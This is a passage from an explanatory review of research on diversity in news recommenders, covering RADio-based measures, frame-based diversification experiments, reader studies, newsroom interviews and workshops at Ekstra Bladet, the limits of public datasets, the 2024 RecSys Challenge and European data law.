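Other groups have since adopted the measures. *Informfully Recommenders* (2025) describes software for news recommendation research that includes all five alongside conventional measures. The software can also display the resulting lists in an app for user studies.

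RADio was designed to evaluate a finished list of recommendations. Most existing diversification methods can't optimise for it directly because they compare articles in pairs, while a divergence is calculated over the whole list. *D-RDW* (2025) presents a recommender that uses target distributions from the start. On data from the Danish tabloid Ekstra Bladet, its lists were among the furthest from the article pool in emotional tone and parties mentioned, but among the closest in topic and difficulty. An algorithm can therefore score high on some measures and low on others at the same time, as the models of democracy require.

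Dattawad, Daffara and Ceron (2025), in *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations*, tried to vary the angle from which articles tell a story. A report on immigration, for example, may treat it as a matter of economics, crime or morality. Their software assigns each article one of 15 such "frames". The recommender then scores how well an article matches the reader's interests and how closely its frame resembles those the reader is used to. It multiplies the second score by a setting called λ and adds the result to the first. A λ of −1 favours unfamiliar frames, 1 favours familiar ones, and 0 has no effect.

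They tested this on news from the Brazilian company Globo and from Ekstra Bladet. In the table, "distance" is RADio's Calibration applied to frames. AUC is the probability that the system ranks an article the reader clicked above one the reader didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Setting | Brazil: distance | Brazil: AUC | Denmark: distance | Denmark: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = −1 (unfamiliar frames) | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
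| λ = 0 (no effect) | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| λ = 1 (familiar frames) | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.60 |

In Brazil the setting worked as intended but made recommendations considerably less accurate. At −1, readers got an average of 1.8 frames that were absent from their history. In Denmark they got only 0.2, because they had already seen almost 12 of the 15 frames. Surprisingly, favouring familiar frames in Denmark also moved the recommendations further from readers' histories, by slightly more than favouring unfamiliar ones did. The Danish results don't support Dattawad and colleagues' description of frames as a powerful and interpretable way to control diversity.

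The frame labels are also unreliable. The classifier was right on 67% of American articles like those it was trained on, and on 53% of 300 Portuguese articles. It did particularly badly on abstract frames such as morality and fairness, yet it gave one of those two labels to about half of the Danish articles. The authors therefore advise caution. They also found that changing the frame often changed the subject, so a reader interested in immigration might get an article on another subject instead of a second view of immigration.

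*Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) defines Alternative Voices as the difference between the frames in a set of candidate articles and those in the reader's history. The measure no longer takes minorities into account. RADio allows researchers to adapt measures in this way, but scores with the same name from different papers may then measure unrelated things.

### Effects on readers

All of these experiments used stored data. Mattis, Masur and colleagues (2025), in *It ain't easy*, tested two of the ideas on people. Judith Möller, a co-author, had helped develop the original measures. The experiment took place in the Netherlands in mid-2023 with 715 participants, according to its data archive, *It Aint Easy* (2024).

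In *Experimenting with Choice Architectures to Enhance News Diversification*, Bruns (2024) describes an experiment that Mattis presented in a conference talk. Participants used a test news app with articles about a proposed Dutch transgender law and then voted on the issue. The researchers varied how activating the language was (low or high) and how much the articles featured alternative voices (low, medium or high). Each participant saw one of the six combinations, with about 120 people per combination. The team then compared support for the policy, tolerance of the outcome, tolerance of other groups, and political participation.

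After controlling for people's background and attitudes, Mattis and colleagues found very small effects at best. They also found that extreme forms of diversification may make readers less satisfied. This is especially a problem for the critical model, which requires both strong emotion and many minority voices.

The study is a fair test of one session with such an app, but a weak test of what a recommender might do over months. A single visit is unlikely to change someone's view of a law that has already been widely debated. Bruns also mentions that positive and negative effects may have cancelled each other out, for instance if the same article won over some readers and annoyed others. The experiment didn't vary Calibration, Fragmentation or Representation, so it provides no evidence about their effects.

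Mattis's dissertation, *Nudging News Engagement* (2025), which includes this experiment, also reports a longer study, a one-week field study that promoted environmental news. Across the dissertation's studies, promotion could make people about 1.5 times as likely to click on an article, and in some cases they remembered the promoted news better. Mattis thinks such small effects may add up over time but calls the approach "by no means a silver bullet". Remembering an article is at least a step towards being informed by it, though still far from taking part in politics.

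### Asking the public what is valuable

A different approach is to let the public help decide what a recommender should promote. In *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders*, Meese and Herbertson (2025) propose doing this through a nationally representative survey in Australia. They cite the limited effects that Mattis and colleagues found and suggest that recommendations based on citizens' judgements might satisfy readers more.

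They plan to collect every article that the commercial site News.com.au publishes in one month. Software would measure how famous the people in each headline are, using Wikipedia page views, and how emotional and surprising the wording is. It would then group similar articles and sample from each group. Survey participants would rate how much the sampled articles matter to them personally and to the public. A model trained on these ratings would predict the public value of other articles, and a recommender could use that prediction as one factor in its ranking.

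The Dutch public broadcaster NPO already does something similar. It uses an app to ask thousands of people a day about the public value of programmes they have watched, and feeds the results into its recommender. Meese and Herbertson would also include people who had not chosen to read the article, which should make the sample less selective.

The survey had not yet taken place when the proposal was published. Predicting public value may be the hardest part, because fame, emotion and surprise are poor clues to it. A change to pension rules could matter a great deal to society, but if the headline is dull, the model would have little to identify the story by. Even accurate predictions would only show which news people consider important, not whether reading it leaves them better informed.

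Vrijenhoek's own studies don't answer that question either. Her interviews and workshops involved media professionals, and the MIND experiment used previously recorded clicks. In the workshop chapter, Vrijenhoek acknowledges that no readers took part and that their goals may differ from those of the people who build the system. She proposes showing readers concrete examples in future sessions so that they can say what they want changed. Nobody yet knows whether a recommender that meets a newsroom's targets on these measures makes its readers better informed or more active citizens.

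## Fieldwork and datasets: what stands in the way of use

Before a newsroom can use any of these measures, its staff must agree on what they want from their recommender, and its developers need the data to measure it. Vrijenhoek studied the first problem by interviewing and working with media professionals, and the second by examining the public datasets that most researchers rely on.

### Twelve views of diversity

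*Diversity of What?* (Vrijenhoek, Daniil and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with twelve people at three Dutch public organisations: six at a broadcaster, four at a library and two at a news organisation. The interviews took place between December 2022 and March 2023, when all three organisations were developing or considering a recommender.

In one part of the interview, each person acted as the recommender. The researchers presented 15 books, programmes or articles, depending on the organisation, and asked for a diverse selection of five. They gave no definition of diversity and no description of the user, because they wanted to hear what people considered as they thought aloud. They then sorted the answers into goals, aspects and tactics.

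Each organisation's goals followed from its mission. The news organisation wanted to keep the widest possible audience well informed. The library wanted to get more people reading and to correct the bias in a collection with many white, male American authors. The broadcaster wanted viewers to recognise themselves in its programmes and to get to know people unlike them. A hypothetical series about a Turkish-Dutch family would let some viewers recognise themselves and introduce others to people unlike them.

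Aspects are the features that should vary. All twelve people mentioned topic, eleven mentioned category or genre, and six mentioned cultural background. Other answers included difficulty, region, popularity, production cost and the people who made an item or appeared in it. Only one person mentioned emotional tone, the basis of the Activation measure. According to the paper, however, these results don't show which aspects matter most.

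The tactics also differed. Some people chose five items unlike each other. Others looked for variety within an item, such as a political programme with guests from most of the major parties. Some started from the user and either matched that person's interests or went beyond them. Others started from society and either mirrored it or favoured what usually gets little attention. Intra-list distance measures only differences between items. RADio also covers the user and society, but it scores the list as a whole, so five balanced articles could score the same as a balanced set of one-sided ones.

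People within the same organisation disagreed too. Some library staff didn't mind if a reader borrowed only comics and manga, while others wanted to steer that reader towards literature. At the broadcaster, one interviewee said that colleagues used "diversity" to mean both giving people different recommendations and showing several perspectives on a topic.

Vrijenhoek and colleagues conclude that a standard definition of diversity is unlikely. They suggest that diversity may be an "essentially contested concept", one whose meaning stays open to debate. If researchers insisted on a single definition, they might end up measuring whatever their data happened to contain. Vrijenhoek and colleagues would rather each organisation spell out what it means by diversity.

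The interviews alone can't establish that agreement is impossible. Such open instructions were bound to produce varied answers, and the interviewees never tried to reach a common position. The sample was also small, and nine of the twelve interviewees were men and eleven were white, so it is a poor guide to what other groups want from a recommender. Several interviewees, for instance, treated LGBTQ themes as diverse in themselves, which assumes a user unfamiliar with them. But the finding that meanings vary doesn't depend on a representative sample, because if people with such similar backgrounds and jobs disagree, a more mixed group probably would too.

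In her dissertation, Vrijenhoek suggests using the list of aspects to extend the earlier measures. For example, calibration could cover whether readers find people of their own age or ethnicity in the news. The system would then have to collect or infer this information about its readers, which she calls "undesirable at best and unlawful at worst". She thinks it may work better to involve the communities concerned in the design, or to let them choose between algorithms.

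### Ekstra Bladet designs its own measures

At Ekstra Bladet, Vrijenhoek asked colleagues from different departments to work out a shared answer. The tabloid reaches almost 30% of Danes online each week and is among the most advanced users of news recommenders in Europe. It had reason to check them because Einarsson and colleagues had found that during the 2022 Danish election, readers with personalised recommendations read slightly more soft news than those who saw only the editors' selection.

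Vrijenhoek held four two-hour sessions, each with seven to ten people from the technical, editorial, business and strategy teams. In the first three, participants discussed the newspaper's mission, set goals for parts of the site and designed measures using RADio's three questions. The researchers then programmed the measures and ran them on Ekstra Bladet's public dataset with four algorithms. A few months later, participants judged the results.

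Participants wanted recommenders to do different things on different parts of the site. A recommender below an article could just try to get the next click, while one on the front page should offer a good mix of current topics. Another would show infrequent visitors the big stories they had missed. One participant said they "don't mind being biased" as long as the newsroom chose the bias.

The discussions led to seven measures:

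| Measure | What participants wanted | What the prototype calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Topic distribution | A mix that represents Ekstra Bladet | Divergence between the categories recommended and those published |
| Surprise | Subjects that are new to the reader but still appealing | Divergence between the topics recommended and those in the reader's history |
| Niche interests | Specialised stories that reach the few people who want them | Share of articles in the bottom quarter for page views |
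| Newsworthiness | Serious news at the top of the page | Share of hard news, with more weight for higher positions |
| Valuable content | More of the paper's own and profitable articles, less agency copy | Share of articles behind the paywall |
| Age | No stories that later events have overtaken | Average number of days since publication |
| Page 9 | Lingerie photos only for readers who look for them | Whether readers who got them had opened such items before |

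Only the first two use a divergence. Surprise is essentially topic Calibration with a high target, and the design includes none of the other four DART measures. One participant said that giving political parties equal time was "not our job" and compared it to public service. Ekstra Bladet therefore found RADio's way of building a measure useful, but had little interest in most of the democratic goals behind the original five.

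In the last session, the participants rejected some of their own definitions. They asked whether weather and crime counted as hard news. They also decided that the split between hard and soft news was a poor guide to newsworthiness, because importance depends on the moment. Drones, for example, were a niche subject for a long time, but when some appeared over Copenhagen, every article about them became breaking news. A recommender would need an up-to-date list of important topics, but the participants were sure that nobody at Ekstra Bladet would maintain one. They suggested leaving this to AI, although they also wanted to understand exactly how each measure worked.

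Most participants read the graphs correctly but doubted their own interpretations. One said, "I think I'm not clever enough to interpret this." Another wanted to know what an editor could do about a bad score. The participants asked to see how a change would affect what readers were shown, perhaps by trying it on a small group first.

The sessions produced a prototype and a list of problems to solve, such as how software could recognise an out-of-date story. Several participants said it was the first time they had spoken to colleagues from the "other" department. The chapter doesn't report that Ekstra Bladet adopted any of the measures on its live site.

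The workshop paper is a case study of one newspaper, and its record of the discussions is incomplete. Only one editorial employee and four members of the technical team attended the second session, in which the group set its goals. Vrijenhoek recorded only the last two sessions, and participants often talked among themselves in Danish, which she doesn't speak. The dissertation lists the paper as under review, and the paper doesn't appear to have been published by December 2026.

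Vrijenhoek also concludes that a recommender that reflects a newsroom's values won't necessarily benefit society, because the participants mostly kept to familiar concerns, such as relevance and a mix of topics. She thinks there may be a limit to what commercial publishers will monitor voluntarily.

### What the public datasets lack

Researchers outside media companies usually depend on public datasets. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek (2025) searched for papers on news recommendation from 2022 to 2024 and found 171 that built and tested a recommender. Of these, 98 (57%) used the MIND dataset. The search left out papers behind a paywall or in languages other than English, so the share in the whole field may differ.

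| | MIND | Adressa | EB-NeRD | Globo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers that used it | 98 | 31 | 9 | 6 |
| Source | MSN News, an aggregator | Norwegian local newspaper | Ekstra Bladet | Brazilian news portal |
| Period | 12 October to 22 November 2019 | January to March 2017 | 27 April to 8 June 2023 | 1 to 16 October 2017 |
| Articles | 160,000 | 48,000 | 125,000 | 46,000 |
| Full text | No, only expired links | No, only expired links | Yes | No |
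| Information about readers | Reading history | Location and device | History, subscription, postcode, sometimes age and gender | Location and device |

Newsrooms generally train their systems on their own data, but the datasets researchers use still matter because newsrooms often take their algorithms from published research. In Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek's cooking analogy, Ekstra Bladet used its own ingredients but followed recipes that researchers had developed with other ingredients. A dataset also influences which algorithms researchers try. MovieLens, a popular film dataset, contains ratings from 1 to 5, and much research went into predicting such ratings.

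None of the four datasets has labels for the viewpoints in its articles. A deliberative recommender can't learn to balance opposing positions unless someone first identifies them. Software could try to extract them from the articles' text, but only EB-NeRD includes that text. MIND puts all political news in one category, so a developer can't tell from the label whether an article concerns Democrats, Republicans or another country.

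The datasets also contain surprisingly little news. About 30% of MIND's articles are classed as news, and nearly half of those concern the United States. News makes up 22% of EB-NeRD and roughly 60% of Adressa, but Adressa's categories mostly describe where something happened.

None of the datasets covers a national election. Ekstra Bladet kept elections and holidays out of its dataset because they could cause unusual behaviour. This makes ordinary clicks easier to predict, but it means researchers can't use the data to test a recommender during an election, when its effect on voters matters most.

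Long-term change is just as hard to study. The longest dataset covers three months, and only 20% of visits in MIND come from people who used the site at least five times. Researchers can't use these records to find out whether a recommender gradually makes readers more knowledgeable or more tolerant. They also can't check whether it serves minorities or poorer readers as well as others, since the data rarely identifies these groups.

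Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek see some unused potential in the existing datasets. EB-NeRD has the text, format and estimated emotional tone of each article, so researchers could use it to study how recommenders handle style. Testing a method on all four datasets would also show whether it works outside the United States. But Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek think even one excellent new dataset wouldn't be enough, because political parties and social groups differ between countries and change over time.

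### A competition that rewarded clicks

EB-NeRD came out in 2024 for the RecSys Challenge, the annual competition of the field's main conference. Ekstra Bladet hosted the challenge that year. Competitors had to predict which of about eleven listed articles a reader had clicked. The organisers said they wanted to "embrace the normative complexities" of recommendation, but they ranked the entries by AUC, which measures only how well a system predicts clicks.

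In *Recommendations for the Recommenders*, Heitz, Inel and Vrijenhoek (2024) describe a system they entered that also aimed for diversity. It takes three steps through a network of readers and articles, going from a reader to an article they clicked, then to another reader who clicked it, and then to another article that second reader clicked. To keep popular articles from dominating, it divides each article's score by the square of the number of readers who clicked it.

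The system often found no route to any of the eleven candidates and ranked them newest first instead. Its AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing, compared with an average of 0.76 for the top three entries. It scored higher than those entries on intra-list distance (0.75 against 0.63) and on novelty, but the authors attribute the gain in novelty to the newest-first rule. The result shows how poorly the task suited their method, but it is weak evidence of a conflict between accuracy and diversity, because an almost random ranking will often look varied.

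The winning entries better support the authors' complaint. *Why Design Choices Matter in Recommender Systems* (Kruse, Lindskow and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best models had similar accuracy but very different results on other measures. According to Vrijenhoek, news made up 42% of the articles recommended by one top entry and only 4% of those recommended by another. An editor would hardly consider these systems equivalent, but the difference did not affect the main ranking.

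Heitz and colleagues call the competition "a missed opportunity", but they criticize the conference and praise Ekstra Bladet's data. They want future hosts to define their other goals precisely, give each its own leaderboard, and then test the best entries on real users, as happened in 2017. Because the organizers change every year, they also propose appointing someone to oversee the competition for longer. More leaderboards would give researchers a reason to work on diversity, but the host would still have to think through the measure for each one.

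### What European law can and can't do

Vrijenhoek had already co-written a commentary on the law of recommenders, *Regulation of news recommenders in the Digital Services Act* (Helberger, van Drunen and colleagues, 2021). It discusses Article 29 of the European Commission's proposal for the act, which dealt with recommenders on very large platforms, and considers what the article could do about their effects on users and society. In the law as adopted, Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations and any options for changing them (Reviglio and Fabbri, 2024). A platform could meet this requirement by disclosing that it ranks posts by expected clicks.

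Disclosure also doesn't give researchers the data they lack. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek don't expect companies to provide it, because a publisher gains little from paying for a dataset that others will use. They argue that the state should support the data behind recommenders, since the European Convention on Human Rights makes it the "ultimate guarantor" of media diversity. Governments have traditionally fulfilled this duty with subsidies, limits on media ownership and public broadcasters, so supporting data would be a new but reasonable extension of it.

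They find that the EU's recent data laws don't meet this need:

- The Data Governance Act requires public bodies to help others reuse their data, but it exempts public broadcasters and cultural institutions.
- The Data Act's rights of access concern connected devices and public authorities.
- The Digital Services Act lets researchers study the risks of large platforms, but probably not use the data to develop alternatives.

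The EU has also offered an €8 million grant for a "media data space", where organisations could share content and audience data. This would make existing data easier to find and combine, but it wouldn't supply data that nobody has collected. People also click differently on sites with different layouts and algorithms, so patterns from one site may get lost in a pooled dataset.

Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek therefore look to public service media for data. These organisations have varied content and a duty to inform the whole population, and several already run recommenders. EU law can do little to make them publish data, because they are regulated mainly at the national level, but they could publish it voluntarily or through the European Broadcasting Union.

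The interviews give some reason for optimism. The Dutch broadcaster already asks viewers whether programmes include multiple perspectives or certain population groups, which is close to the information the public datasets lack. In *Balanced Public Service Media Recommendation Trade-offs with a Light Carbon Footprint*, Hauck, Huber and colleagues (2025) also released usage data from a public service media platform. Privacy may be the harder problem. The most useful dataset would follow people for a long time and record their political leanings and social group, which would also make it risky to publish. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek acknowledge that privacy may sometimes outweigh the need for diversity, but they don't specify when.

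### The case for imperfect solutions

Vrijenhoek thinks newsrooms should start measuring diversity despite these obstacles. Those that wait for a perfect measure will probably keep counting clicks. She argues for "consciously imperfect solutions", with limits that everyone understands and accepts, which people can improve later.

The workshops offer some support for this. The researchers had deliberately made the measure of niche interests too simple, and participants soon raised the useful objection that an article might have few readers "because it was just bad". They found it easier to criticise a concrete measure than to define a niche article in the abstract.

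Getting everyone to understand and accept the limits takes sustained work. Vrijenhoek advises newsrooms to build their own systems, involve editors from the beginning and appoint someone who can mediate between departments. This may be feasible for a large publisher, but probably not for a local newspaper with one developer.

Vrijenhoek's dissertation starts from Western European ideas about public service media and the role of news in society. She notes that these may not apply in the Global South, the United States or even other parts of Europe. She hopes that people elsewhere can use the same process with their own values, but she hasn't tested this.

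The strongest objection is that a company could announce a good diversity score on an imperfect measure and change nothing, or even use the score to argue against regulation. Vrijenhoek replies, as she does to Munn's criticism of AI ethics principles, that a company defining a measure has to be explicit about what it values.

Once the workshops had turned "newsworthiness" into a list of categories, anyone could ask why crime did or didn't count as newsworthy. But a clear definition doesn't commit a newsroom to acting on the result. The target for paywalled articles was "included but not too much", with no figure for the limit and no agreed response if an algorithm exceeded it. Vrijenhoek says further research has to develop safeguards against this kind of misuse.
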